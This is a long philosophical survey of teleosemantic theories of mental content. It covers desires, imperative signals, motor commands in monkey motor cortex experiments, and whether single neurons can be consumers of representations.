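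Some philosophers identify desires with states of the brain's reward system, which reinforces behaviour. On one version, to desire something is for this system to respond to it as a reward when it arrives. On a revised version, it is for the system to predict beforehand that the thing will be rewarding. Either version might identify which outcome in the chain the animal desires, since the system may respond to eating and not to having offspring. But if the system responds most directly to a sweet taste, the theory needs a further reason to say that the animal desires food and not the taste.

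Desires for new things pose a second difficulty. Shea describes an experiment in which rats repeatedly saw a light come on when food arrived. The rats later learned to do things that turned the light on, even though food no longer came with it. A state that had described the light seems to have come to direct the rat to turn it on. No ancestor of the rat benefited from turning on that light, so the state's new function must either come from learning or derive from the mechanism that forms new desires. The state could have this function from the start only if the function derives from that mechanism.

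Human desires can be even newer. Someone might want to stand on Mars, although nobody has done it and so it could not have been rewarded during learning. If beliefs and desires share vehicles, the desire could get its content from its parts. A person who can think about standing and about Mars can believe that someone is standing on Mars, and the desire would concern the same condition. Papineau cannot explain all desires this way, because his account of beliefs already depends on desires. He would have to start with simple desires, such as hunger, use them to explain some beliefs, and then use the concepts in those beliefs to explain more elaborate desires.

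The third difficulty is that some desires never help, such as the desire to change the past or to remain childless. Nobody can change the past, so that desire has never produced its object. This case alone doesn't refute the account, because something that has never worked can still have a derived function, as in the example of the chameleon's green skin. The desire to remain childless is harder to explain. If the mechanism that forms desires has the function of promoting reproduction, it is unclear how it could give one of its products the function of preventing reproduction. A defender could say that the mechanism promotes reproduction only on the whole, by producing desires that each have the function of bringing about whatever is desired. But then the function depends on the content, and the account was supposed to explain the content by the function. The defender needs an independent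 source for the content, and the shared concepts just described are the most promising one.

### Commands and reports in signalling games

David Lewis (1969) and, later, Brian Skyrms studied signals using simple games. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act, and both players benefit if the act suits the state. With two states, two signals and two acts, the players may come to use one signal for the first state and the first act, and the other for the second state and act. "The first state holds" and "do the first act" are then equally good interpretations of the first signal. Skyrms accepts that all signals have both kinds of content.

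Lewis distinguished commands from reports by whether the receiver has to deliberate. Someone who receives the message "attack by sea" can comply, but someone who learns that the British are coming has to work out what to do. Simon Huttegger later built the possibility of deliberation into a signalling game. Shea objects that this doesn't apply to simple systems, in which nobody deliberates.

Kevin Zollman instead distinguishes reports from commands by whether they carry more information about states of the world or about acts. Reports carry more about states, and commands carry more about acts. Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, use a signalling game to model pain and conclude that its content is mostly imperative. Itches, for example, have many different causes, which share little except that scratching helps. An itch therefore carries less information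 about its cause than about what the animal will do.

Two invented cases show how the measure works. In the first, an animal has one of four equally likely injuries. A cut or a burn produces one signal, and the animal then always pulls the limb away. A sprain or a fracture produces the other signal, and the animal then always keeps the limb still. In the second, a predator is present half the time. One signal occurs whenever there is a predator, and the animal then runs or hides with equal probability. The other occurs whenever there is none, and the animal then feeds or rests with equal probability. Uncertainty is measured in bits, with one bit for two equally likely possibilities and two bits for four.

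| Case | Uncertainty about | Before the signal | After the signal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | State | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Injuries | Act | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Predators | State | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Predators | Act | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the first case, the signal leaves one bit of uncertainty about the injury and none about the act, so it seems to be a command. In the second case the reverse is true, so it seems to be a report. But this result depends on how we measure information. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, say that a state has purely imperative content if it is more informative about behaviour than about the world. They measure this by mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty. That reduction is one bit in every row, so their principle classifies both signals as pushmi-pullyu. We get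 the intuitive result only if we measure the uncertainty that remains or the proportion removed. In the first case, the signal removes half of the uncertainty about the injury and all of the uncertainty about the act.

Mutual information does distinguish descriptive from directive content when the sender is unreliable. Suppose there are two equally likely states, the sender chooses the right signal 90 per cent of the time, and the act always follows the signal. The signal then carries about 0.53 bits about the state and 1 bit about the act, so it counts as a command with no descriptive content. If the sender became perfectly reliable, both figures would be 1 bit, and the signal would also become a report. A function-based theory avoids this odd result, because it treats the signal as a report all along, one that was false 10 per cent of the time.

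A similar problem arises for behaviour. If an arm is paralysed, the motor command for raising it carries no information about whether it will rise, so the measure no longer gives the command directive content. But the command is still an instruction that the arm is failing to carry out. The measure also doesn't require that anything benefit from the signal. If four kinds of tremor can each dislodge a boulder, and the boulder always blocks the same path when it falls, the fall is a better guide to the blocked path than to which kind of tremor caused it. Yet the fall does not command anything to block the path.

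Martínez and Barlassina offer their principle as fallible evidence, not as a definition. They combine it with a second heuristic, that a state is more likely to be imperative the closer it is to the production of behaviour, and apply both to valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experiences. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that a backache represents the condition of the back as bad. Martínez and Barlassina argue that its content is closer to "less of this!", because unpleasant states carry much more information about behaviour than about the world, and occur late in the process that leads from the senses to action. They recognise that Shea distinguishes the two kinds of content by what they explain, but think that in the cases they consider this difference always depends on a difference in information. Even if they are right about those cases, the two approaches can give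 different answers about the motor command that also adjusts a person's balance. Its close tie to behaviour suggests that it is a pure command, but it also serves as a sign of where the arm will be, which is used to adjust the legs.

### Motor commands as predictions

According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to keep its prediction errors small. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, describe two ways to do this. Suppose the brain predicts the input it would receive if the arm were at 30 degrees, but the actual input corresponds to 20 degrees. The brain can revise its hypothesis to 20 degrees, which is how the theory explains perception. Or it can keep the hypothesis and move the arm to 30 degrees, which is how the theory explains action. For action, the relevant input is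 proprioceptive, meaning that it comes from sensors in the muscles and joints.

Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed a version of this idea in which the signals from the motor cortex to the spinal cord are predictions of proprioceptive input, not commands. Reflexes in the spinal cord then contract the muscles until the input matches the predictions. If this is right, the brain may seem to contain only descriptions, some of which the body makes true.

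But describing and directing still differ. When the movement begins, the arm is at 20 degrees, so the prediction of 30 is wrong. The quickest correction would be to change the prediction to 20, but the motor system keeps it fixed. If changing it were just as good, the arm would never move. Selection presumably favoured such predictions because they got arms to where the animal needed them, which makes them directive on both Millikan's and Shea's accounts. Pain and Mann likewise associate perception with one direction of fit and action with the other, although they explain both with a single mechanism.

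By Shea's definition, the prediction does not have descriptive content, because the arm reaches 30 degrees only as a result of the prediction. This holds even if, as a defender of the purely descriptive view could say, the prediction is that the arm is about to be at 30 degrees, which is true if the arm gets there. The prediction could have descriptive content as well if some other system, such as the one that controls balance, relied on it, but it would still be directive. Similarly, Anscombe's shopper could write "things I will buy" at the top of his list, but if he came home with margarine, the mistake would still be in his shopping.

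If the theory is true, however, a neuroscientist could not tell from a signal's form whether it is a description or an instruction (its direction of fit), because predictions of the same form would serve in both perception and action. The neuroscientist would have to find out what happens when the prediction and the input disagree, and in particular whether the system's function is to change the prediction or to move the arm.

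## When a motor signal is an instruction and when it is only a cause

A motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract when it fires, and the heart moves oxygen and nutrients around the body by pumping blood. Both effects are functions in the selected-effects sense. But Ward thinks the motor neuron's firing doesn't represent the command "contract!", just as the heart doesn't tell the blood to distribute oxygen. She calls such states triggers, because they reliably bring about a specific behaviour without representing it.

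According to Ramsey, receptors respond to a condition without representing it. Triggers are their motor counterpart. The usual ways of distinguishing representations from receptors don't distinguish instructions from triggers. On one account, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, but an instruction to grasp a cup can't track a grasp that hasn't happened yet. Another account requires that a state be able to occur when what it represents is absent, but all motor signals, including triggers, meet this requirement because they come before their effects.

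### One outcome through several behaviours

Ward asks what we gain by mentioning an instruction when we explain behaviour. Suppose someone intends to get the last ingredient for dinner. They might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have. The intention explains why these different behaviours would all get them the same ingredient, which a list of their movements would not. If a state always caused the same behaviour, a simple causal explanation would be enough.

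On her account, a directive state represents an outcome if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It makes a specific causal contribution to the outcome, which means roughly that fine-grained changes in the state produce fine-grained changes in the outcome.
2. It can contribute to the outcome through different behaviours.

The condition about specificity excludes states that support every action equally. For example, the states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced while they throw a ball don't represent throwing. The condition about different behaviours excludes the motor neuron and the heart, because each has only one way to produce its effect. A state meets this condition if it could produce its effect in different ways, even if it never has. For example, a brain state that has always caused grasping with the same finger movements still represents grasping if it would cause different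 movements after the person lost a finger.

This test is stricter than Millikan's theory. In the earlier example of a cell that guides an animal's turns, a rate of 50 spikes per second had the directive content "turn 20 degrees to the right". On Ward's account, the rate would be only a trigger if it always tensed the same leg muscles by the same amount. It could represent the turn if it tensed different muscles depending on how the animal was standing, and the animal still ended up facing the same way.

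### Price's earlier proposal

In her 2001 book *Functions in Mind*, Carolyn Price also wanted to explain why the heart issues no instructions. Ward considers two readings of her answer. On one reading, a state has directive content if the system that responds to it selects movements that have different functions on different occasions. A person may raise an arm to greet a friend or to shield their eyes from the sun, so we have to mention the person's goal to explain why raising the arm was appropriate. The movement of the blood always has the same function, so mentioning a goal would add nothing to the explanation.

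Ward objects that, on this reading of Price, representations would have to control even a bacterium's flagellum, the whip-like structure it swims with. The flagellum may carry the bacterium towards food on one occasion and away from danger on another, so the reading would require representations however simple the bacterium's internal workings.

The other reading also requires that different internal states cause the movement on the different occasions. The bee dance meets this requirement because different dances can prompt the same wing movements, which can take a bee to different places depending on the wind. Ward agrees that the dance is directive, but her reason is that one dance can prompt whatever movements are needed to reach one place.

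The two accounts disagree about an animal whose navigation system only ever guides it back to its birthplace to mate. Price denies that this system needs to represent a goal, since the movements it produces always have the same function. Ward thinks it could represent the birthplace if a single state made the animal swim when in water and fly when in air, always in the right direction. Ward's view seems better, because having only one goal doesn't prevent an animal from representing it. Ward notes that parts of Price's book suggest a condition close to Ward's own, and Shea also reads Price that way.

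### A version based on functions, and some objections

Ward's account is causal, but she points out that a teleosemanticist could adapt it. The state would need the *function* of bringing about the outcome through different behaviours, not just the ability to do so.

The adapted version handles failure better, because a state could keep its function even if paralysis stopped it from causing a grasp. It also excludes side effects. A state that makes a monkey grasp things will also tire its hand, whichever fingers it uses, and a stronger grip will tire the hand more. On the causal version, the state seems to represent a tired hand as well as a grasp. The adapted version avoids this result because tiring the hand is not the state's function, but it still leaves the problem of choosing one useful effect from a chain, as with hunger.

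It is unclear how to count behaviours under either version. A motor neuron connects to its muscle at many points, so someone could say it has many ways of making the muscle contract. Similarly, a heart beating 80 times a minute could count as a different behaviour from it beating 90 times. Ward suggests that the purpose of the explanation might determine which differences matter, but then whether a state is a representation would depend on what a researcher wants to explain. She also suggests counting two behaviours as different only if the consumer treats them differently, but this may just raise the same problem about how to count the consumer's responses. For limb movements, at least, a reasonable working standard is whether the behaviours require different muscles.

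Ward's account also appears to conflict with the signalling-game view that a state is more directive the more tightly it is tied to behaviour. She replies that this criterion only distinguishes kinds of content in states already assumed to be signals. If it were also used to decide whether something is a signal at all, the heartbeat would count as a command.

Finally, Ward's account implies that neuroscientists are often wrong to say that motor activity represents a command, which is close to Shea's objection to Price. Ward accepts this implication and thinks scientists use the word "represent" too freely. Whether she is right about a particular signal depends on what happens to the signal, the muscles and the outcome when circumstances change. Experimenters have studied this in monkeys.

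### The population vector

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others, each 12.5 centimetres away in a different direction. They recorded from 282 cells in the arm area of the motor cortex. The rates of 224 cells fitted this formula, where b and k are constants for each cell:

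rate = b + k × cos(angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction)

For one cell, b and k were both about 17 spikes per second, so the formula gives about 35 for a reach in the cell's preferred direction, 17 for a reach at right angles to it, and almost zero for a reach in the opposite direction.

To combine the cells, they gave each one an arrow along its preferred direction with a length of (rate − b), reversing the arrow if this number was negative. The sum of the arrows is the population vector. In an invented example, four cells prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, with b = 20 and k = 10. During a reach at 30°, they fire at about 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15 spikes per second. Subtracting 20 leaves 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5. The arrows add up to 17.3 along 0° and 10 along 90°, which gives a vector at 30°.

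With the 224 real cells, the vector was 15.8° away from the actual movement on average. In a second monkey, with only 12 cells available, it was about 30° away, but 12 cells chosen at random from the first monkey gave no better accuracy.

The vector does not depend on the arm moving. When monkeys had to wait between half a second and three seconds before reaching, it pointed in the direction of the coming reach during the wait. In *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector* (1989), a monkey had to move its arm 90 degrees anticlockwise from the direction of a light. Before the arm moved, the vector first pointed in the direction of the light, then turned towards the direction of the movement at an average of 732 degrees per second. At that speed, a 90-degree turn takes about an eighth of a second.

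These results make it hard to dismiss the activity as feedback from the moving arm. But it was the experimenters who added the cells' vectors together, and the sum could point the right way even if the cells only drove muscles. Like the cells, a muscle is more active for some directions than for others, and its activity often follows a cosine curve. If each cell drove one muscle, and the cells' preferred directions were spread evenly, their vectors would still add up to roughly the direction of the reach. The rates also vary with more than direction. Kettner, Schwartz and Georgopoulos (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, found that 63.9 per cent of 274 cells changed their rate with the position in which the monkey was holding its hand.

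### Muscles or movements

In *Muscle and Movement Representations in the Primary Motor Cortex*, Kakei, Hoffman and Strick (1999) separated muscle activity from movement direction by varying the position of the forearm. They trained a monkey to move its wrist in eight directions with its palm facing down, facing up, and halfway between. To raise its hand, the monkey had to extend its wrist when the palm faced down but flex it when the palm faced up.

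Turning the forearm by 180 degrees should leave a cell's preferred direction unchanged if its firing follows direction in space, but should shift it by 180 degrees if its firing follows the angle of the wrist joint. The preferred directions of muscles shifted by an intermediate amount, 71 degrees on average. Of the 88 cells with clear tuning in all three forearm positions, 16 shifted unsystematically, and the other 72 fell into two groups.

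| What the firing might follow | Expected shift | Cells that fitted | Their average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in space | 0° | 44 | 12° |
| Muscle activity | 46° to 90° | 28 | 70° |
| Angle of the wrist joint | 180° | None | – |

The 28 muscle-like cells resemble triggers, though they may be several steps away from the muscles. The other 44 are better candidates for directive representations, because their preferred direction stayed nearly the same when the muscles needed for the movement changed. However, the peak rates of 27 of these 44 changed considerably with the position of the forearm, so the group was not completely independent of the muscles.

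Ward's account also requires these cells to help cause the movement. Kakei and colleagues could not tell whether either group sends commands to the spinal cord. Both groups fired at about the same time before the movement, and brief electrical stimulation near either kind of cell made wrist or finger muscles contract. The cells came from a single monkey with more than eight years of training, so the proportions of the two kinds may not be typical.

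### Stimulation that leads to one posture

Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002), in *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, provide more direct evidence about causes. Earlier researchers had usually stimulated the motor cortex for less than 50 milliseconds, which makes muscles twitch. Graziano and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex for 500 milliseconds, about as long as a monkey takes to reach for something. At one site, stimulation made the monkey's hand close into a grip and move to its mouth, wherever the hand started, and made the mouth open. At 279 of 324 sites in two monkeys, stimulation brought some part of the body to a repeatable final posture.

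Stimulating another site left the elbow partly bent. Graziano and colleagues fixed the arm in different positions and recorded from its muscles during shorter stimulation. When the arm was straight, stimulation activated the biceps, which bends the elbow. When the arm was fully bent, the same stimulation activated the triceps, which straightens it. Opposite muscle activity would therefore move the elbow toward the same posture, as Ward's second condition requires. Moving the electrode across the cortex also changed the hand's final height and sideways position in an orderly way, which is some evidence of the specificity she asks for.

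A simpler mechanism could also bring the arm to one posture from different starting points. If stimulation gave the biceps and triceps fixed tensions, the elbow would settle at one angle, like a door held between two springs. The muscle recordings count against this at the site where they were made, because the tensions there were not fixed. Another test is to add a weight to the wrist, which should make an arm held by fixed tensions sag. Graziano, Aflalo and Cooke (2005), in *Arm Movements Evoked by Electrical Stimulation in the Motor Cortex of Monkeys*, used a 90-gram weight, about 30 per cent of the arm's estimated weight. The hand still rose to a similar height at 74 per cent of the sites they tested, but ended significantly lower at the other 26 per cent. Some sites therefore seem to produce more flexible movements than others.

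The flexibility has limits even at the better sites. In the 2002 study, when an obstacle stood between the hand and the mouth, the hand hit it and stayed pressed against it until the stimulation ended. This suggests that the stimulation specifies a posture rather than the goal of getting the hand to the mouth by any available route.

Electrical current also activates many neurons at once, and critics argue that it may spread to other circuits or override the brain's normal activity. Aflalo and Graziano, in *Partial tuning of motor cortex neurons to final posture*, therefore recorded from neurons while monkeys moved freely. The neurons' preferred final postures matched those that stimulation produced. Their tuning to final posture was "limited but significant", so posture is at most part of what their natural firing specifies.

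### Grasping with reversed pliers

Umiltà and colleagues (2008), in *When pliers become fingers in the monkey motor system*, separated the goal of grasping from the hand movements used to achieve it. They trained monkeys to pick up food with ordinary pliers, which grip when the fingers close, and with reversed pliers, which grip when the fingers open. They recorded from 113 neurons that fired during grasping, 55 in a premotor area called F5 and 58 in the primary motor cortex. Neurons that fired when the monkeys grasped with their hands also fired when they grasped with either kind of pliers. Umiltà and colleagues conclude that these motor areas are organised around goals.

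A neuron that fires for both tools can't simply specify closing the fingers. But it might specify closing the tips of the pliers, rather than the goal of taking hold of food. Distinguishing these would require a test in which the tips closed in the same way with nothing to grasp. The experiment also only recorded the neurons, so it shows that they fired during grasping despite different finger movements, but not that their firing would cause grasping through each of those movements.

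### Motor representations and intentions

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, use experiments of this kind to argue that some motor representations are about outcomes such as grasping, and not only about joints and muscles. Some studies keep the outcome the same while the movement changes, as with the pliers, or when an animal grasps with its hand or its mouth. These bear on Ward's condition. Others keep the movement the same while the outcome changes, as when a monkey grasps food either to eat it or to put it somewhere. These bear on Price's condition, because different states may prompt the same grasp when it has different functions.

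A motor signal can carry information about an outcome without representing it, so Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that the information also guides planning and monitoring. For example, the best way to grasp a heavy frying pan depends on whether one is about to carry it or empty it. The motor system also has to predict the effects of its commands, and doing this joint by joint would be hard because the human hand alone can move in over 20 independent ways. Representing outcomes would make this easier, so it is plausible that the motor system represents them, but their usefulness doesn't prove that it does.

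Butterfill and Sinigaglia think that even if motor states can represent outcomes, they are not a kind of intention, because the two differ in format. A line on a map and a list of written directions can describe the same route, but some tasks are easier with one than with the other. Intentions have the format of sentences, so a person can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having chosen the bridges. Motor representations seem to depend on the limits of the body. When people judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand, they are less accurate if the hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own. Rotated letters produce no comparable effect. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, do not show this difference between hands and letters.

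The difference in format creates what Butterfill and Sinigaglia call the interface problem. If someone intends to pull a lever, their motor system should represent reaching for that lever and not for a nearby button, and the match shouldn't be an accident. Translating the intention into a motor format would explain the match, but nobody knows how such a translation would work. Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest instead that an intention can have the content "do that", where "that" refers to an action through a motor representation of it. In the same way, the instruction "follow this route" can rely on a map without describing the route. An intention's content would then depend partly on what a motor state represents, so philosophers could not explain motor content simply by saying that it comes from intentions.

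### Motor cortex as a pattern generator

Some neuroscientists think it is a mistake to ask which feature of a movement each neuron represents. In 2012 Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and their colleagues proposed that motor cortex during a reach is better understood as a dynamical system, in which the population's current activity largely determines what it does next. On this view, preparing to reach puts the population into a suitable starting state. Its activity then follows roughly rhythmic patterns, which combine to produce the activity needed to drive the muscles.

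An invented example with two neurons shows how this differs from a code for direction. The numbers are firing rates above or below a baseline. Neuron 1 drives a muscle. Each neuron's rate changes according to the rate of the other, and the rule is the same for every reach:

change in neuron 1 = −c × neuron 2

change in neuron 2 = c × neuron 1

If the constant c makes a full cycle last 400 milliseconds, two starting states develop as follows.

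| Time | Left reach: neuron 1 | Left reach: neuron 2 | Right reach: neuron 1 | Right reach: neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | +10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 100 ms | 0 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| 200 ms | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 |

Neuron 1 fires more for leftward reaches at the start but more for rightward ones at 200 milliseconds, so an experimenter who recorded only the start would say that it prefers leftward reaches. Neuron 2 distinguishes the directions at 100 milliseconds, but it drives no muscle, and its function is to produce the next value of neuron 1. The dynamical model also accounts for many features of real motor cortex neurons that are puzzling if each neuron stands for a fixed direction. It is also consistent with the population vector pointing in the direction of the upcoming reach while a monkey waits, since different reaches need different starting states.

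The same table would result if another brain area activated the two neurons in this order and they merely passed the signal on, so a rotating pattern does not prove that the population generates its own activity. Disturbing the neurons partway through a reach could distinguish the two cases. If the neurons generate the pattern, their activity should continue from the new state according to the same rule, but if they only relay a signal, it should quickly return to the pattern of their input.

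This would settle how the activity arises, but a self-generated pattern could still have directive content. The starting state makes a specific contribution to the reach, since a different starting state produces a different reach. On Ward's account, whether it represents the place the hand should reach depends on what happens when the arm starts somewhere else or carries a weight. If the same starting state always produced the same muscle activity, the hand would miss, and the state would be only a complex trigger for the movement. If the muscle activity changed so that the hand still arrived, the state could represent the target. An experimenter could then shift the starting state slightly and check whether the hand went to a correspondingly different place, with the muscle activity again adjusting for the weight. On the function-based version, the experimenter would also need to know whether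 earlier reaches to such places explain why the brain now prepares that state.

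## Whether neurons can be readers of a firing rate

Teleosemantic theories explain a state's content partly by how its consumer responds to it. In the examples so far, the consumer was a fairly large system, such as the one that makes a toad snap. But a neuron affects other cells mainly at synapses, so its firing rate usually affects another neuron most directly. Neuroscientists often say that the second neuron "reads" the first. In 2012 the philosopher Rosa Cao argued that single neurons are poor readers, and that their signals therefore have little or no content about the outside world.

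### Cao's two conditions

Cao starts from models in which a sender produces a signal and a receiver responds to it. On her view, the signal has genuine content only if the receiver has some flexibility in how it responds and is competent, meaning that it can use the signals it receives to gain rewards from its environment.

The competence condition reflects the basic idea of teleosemantics, that content depends on what made the receiver's responses succeed. For that to work, something has to count as success for the receiver. The flexibility condition excludes mere causal chains. A domino struck by another can only fall, but a bee that watches a dance can fly out or stay in the hive.

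Some bacteria are competent receivers. They release a molecule that builds up when many of them are close together, and their neighbours respond to it by forming a biofilm, a layer that can keep the colony attached to a surface with plenty of nutrients. Each bacterium can leave more descendants as a result. Most neurons, by contrast, don't divide once mature, so they have no descendants for selection to favour. When a toad eats a worm, the nutrients reach each of its neurons through the blood, whether or not that neuron helped catch the worm.

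A neuron can still gain or lose something. Many developing neurons die unless they obtain growth factors from the cells they connect to, and dopamine may strengthen synapses that were active before a reward. But other cells provide these benefits, so if the benefits count as the neuron's rewards, its environment is the tissue around it, and the signals it receives would be about that tissue. A signal might mean "the cells upstream are active" or "dopamine is about to arrive", but not "there is a worm to the left".

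The same input can make a neuron fire on one occasion and not on another, depending on its other inputs, and its synapses change with experience. This gives neurons some flexibility, but their possible responses are mostly different patterns of spikes, while a toad can turn, approach, snap or flee. Cao concludes that signalling between single neurons is "only weakly semantic at best".

Her competence condition is stricter than Millikan's theory, which requires a consumer to have a function but not to receive a reward. The heart has the function of pumping because pumping helped the whole animal survive. Similarly, a neuron that drives the toad's jaw could have the function of helping to start a snap when there is prey, because doing so helped the toad eat in the past. The neuron would then be competent even though the toad receives the benefit.

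Cao could reply that this makes the toad the real receiver, and for most neurons this is a good reply. Suppose 1,000 neurons each specify a direction, and an animal turns by the average. If 999 of them specify 20 degrees and one specifies 40, the animal turns by 20.02 degrees. The one neuron changes the turn so little that the animal's success or failure is little evidence of what that neuron's inputs mean.

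One exception is the Mauthner cell. Most fish have two of these large neurons, and a single spike in one of them can trigger a fast turn away from a threat. The inputs to this cell could mean "danger on this side", since the cell's response largely determines whether the fish gets away. But the cell has almost no flexibility, because its spike always helps to start the same kind of movement.

Cao thinks that representing the world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism, to which any set of neurons contributes only a little. But if a part of an animal can be competent on the animal's behalf, her conditions don't obviously require a receiver that large. The toad's prey-catching system responds to a worm by turning or snapping, depending on where the worm is, and these responses determine whether the toad eats. The system therefore seems to meet both conditions, while a single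 neuron within it does not.

Rorot (2025) defends a more unified view of biological signalling, in which communication at every scale involves a sender, a receiver and a signal. Cao can accept that neurons communicate in this sense, because describing the causal structure doesn't settle whether a signal is about a worm or about a neighbouring cell.

### Rate, timing, pattern or structure

The choice of consumer also affects which physical feature of the activity carries the content. The table shows two invented spike trains with the same rate.

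| Train | Times of spikes within 200 milliseconds | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120, 140, 160, 180 | 50 per second |
| Bursts | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 100, 104, 108, 112, 116 | 50 per second |

Suppose each spike raises a receiving neuron's voltage by 1 unit, and this increase decays to 37 per cent of its size after 10 milliseconds. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches 2 units, and the voltage then returns to zero. In the even train, only 14 per cent of the previous increase remains when the next spike arrives, so the voltage never rises above about 1.2 and the neuron does not fire. In a burst, the third spike raises the voltage to 1 + 0.67 + 0.45 = 2.12, so the neuron fires once per burst.

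The difference in timing affects this neuron and any larger consumer that depends on it, but it would not affect a motor system that counts the spikes over 200 milliseconds and turns the animal accordingly. Under the mapping rule from the earlier example of the turning cell, "direction = rate − 30 degrees", both trains would mean that there is a target 20 degrees to the right. If an axon branches to both kinds of consumer, its spikes could even have one content because of their number and another because of their timing.

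A consumer can also respond to a population pattern. Suppose a third neuron fires only when the sum of the rates of the two motion-sensitive neurons in the table near the start is above 60. It will fire for motion at 30°, where the sum is 80, but not at −30°, where the sum is 43, even though the neuron that prefers 0° fires at the same rate for both.

The third neuron is sensitive to the pattern, but it is no more competent by Cao's standard. It also fires for motion at 0° and 60°, where the sum is 73 both times, so further neurons are needed to resolve the ambiguity in its rate. A consumer would need several cells like this one to distinguish all five directions in the table. Treating populations as the vehicles therefore tends to require larger consumers too.

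Neural activity of any kind is brief, but an animal can remember for months where it found food. Neuroscientists call the lasting trace of a memory an engram. Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* lists molecules, synapses and groups of neurons among the proposed engrams. If the engram is a set of synapses, it is hard to say what reads it, because other parts of the brain respond to the activity that the synapses shape, not to the synapses directly. In Garson and Papineau's example of the rat that learns to bite red things, the synapse that survives connects a colour-sensitive neuron to one that triggers feeding. We could say that this synapse stores the information that red things are edible, or that it is part of the consumer, because it determines how the feeding system responds to the colour-sensitive neuron.

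Mace distinguishes two difficulties in identifying the vehicle of a memory. The first is deciding where its boundaries lie. If an experimenter identifies a group of 100 neurons and a better technique adds 5, the larger group might be a better estimate of the same vehicle or a different vehicle. The second is choosing between candidates at different scales, which is hard because an intervention that changes the group of neurons usually changes synapses and molecules too. Researchers can make a vehicle easier to recognise again by ignoring detail, for example by smoothing spike trains, but the ignored detail may be what carries the content.

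A teleosemanticist can reply that the vehicle is whatever the consumer is sensitive to. This principle is reasonable, and Mace accepts that a downstream area must be sensitive to a representation's properties. But it is difficult to apply, because researchers can't hold the rest of the brain constant while they change one candidate vehicle. Mace thinks these problems favour pragmatism about vehicles over the assumption that neuroscience has discovered vehicles that exist naturally in the brain.

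### What a bit rate leaves out

Neuroscientists can measure how much information a spike train carries without knowing what its vehicle or its consumer is. They use the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, which also supplies the measure of mutual information from the signalling examples. For a stimulus S and a response R, it is:

information = uncertainty about S − uncertainty about S once R is known

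Suppose a target is equally likely to be at −20, 0 or 20 degrees, and a cell always fires at 10, 30 or 50 spikes per second respectively. Before the cell fires, the uncertainty about the target's position is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Afterwards it is zero, so the response carries about 1.58 bits. If the target moves at random every 200 milliseconds and each response lasts 200 milliseconds, the cell transmits about 7.9 bits per second.

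The figure would be the same if the cell fired at 50 for targets on the left and at 10 for targets on the right. It would also be the same for a cell that responded in this way to three equally likely temperatures. A bit rate measures how well the responses distinguish between alternatives, but not what the alternatives are or whether any response is an error. An experimenter who reports that a cell carries 7.9 bits per second about direction knows that the information is about direction from how the experiment was set up, not from the bit rate.

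A bit rate also doesn't show that a consumer can use the information. Ten spikes can be arranged in about 17 trillion ways in a 200-millisecond period divided into 100 slots of 2 milliseconds. A sender that used all of these arrangements equally often could transmit 44 bits in that time, but a consumer that only counts spikes would receive none of those bits, because every arrangement has the same count.

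However, measuring a bit rate depends partly on assumptions about function. To estimate how much a sensory neuron can transmit, an experimenter has to choose a set of stimuli, and the estimate will be too low if the neuron is poorly suited to them. Researchers therefore often use natural scenes, assuming that sensory systems adapted to them. Although this assumption about function affects the estimate, nobody could infer the assumption from the bit rate alone.

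Some theorists try to derive content from statistics alone. Marius Usher's theory compares probabilities instead of relying on a total. A state represents something if that thing is more likely than anything else to produce the state, and if the state raises the probability of that thing more than any other state does. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, test this against the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator meets 40 bees and 60 droneflies, and 60 per cent of each produce a certain state in it. The state then occurs with 24 bees and 36 droneflies.

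The state causes the predator to leave the insect alone, which makes sense only if the state represents bees, or something dangerous. But on Usher's theory it can't represent bees, because bees are no more likely than droneflies to produce it. Artiga and Sebastián also object to making content depend on how common things are, since someone could then change what an animal represents by killing some bees. A consumer-based theory avoids this result, because leaving the insect alone helped the predator only when the insect was a bee.

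One brain state can track another better than it tracks the world, just as an MT neuron's firing tracks the retina at least as well as it tracks a moving ball. In *Information and Metacognition*, Sebastián and Artiga describe a late visual state that occurs when a red object moves and that depends on an earlier state that registers motion. Usher's theory gives no reason to think that the late state represents the object rather than representing the earlier state. But a state that represents another representation has a different role in the mind from one that represents a moving object. If Cao is right about neurons, the statistics and the neuron's rewards both support the view that its firing represents other neurons.

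### Critics of encoding

Brette objects to the idea of a neural code. When researchers say that a spike count encodes some property, the correspondence between the two depends on experimental conditions that the count doesn't specify. For instance, 40 spikes per second might correspond to motion 30 degrees from a cell's preferred direction when the dots are bright, but to motion exactly in that direction when they are faint. The experimenter knows how bright the dots are, but this cell's firing alone doesn't provide that information to the rest of the brain. Brette also argues that a code carries information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known.

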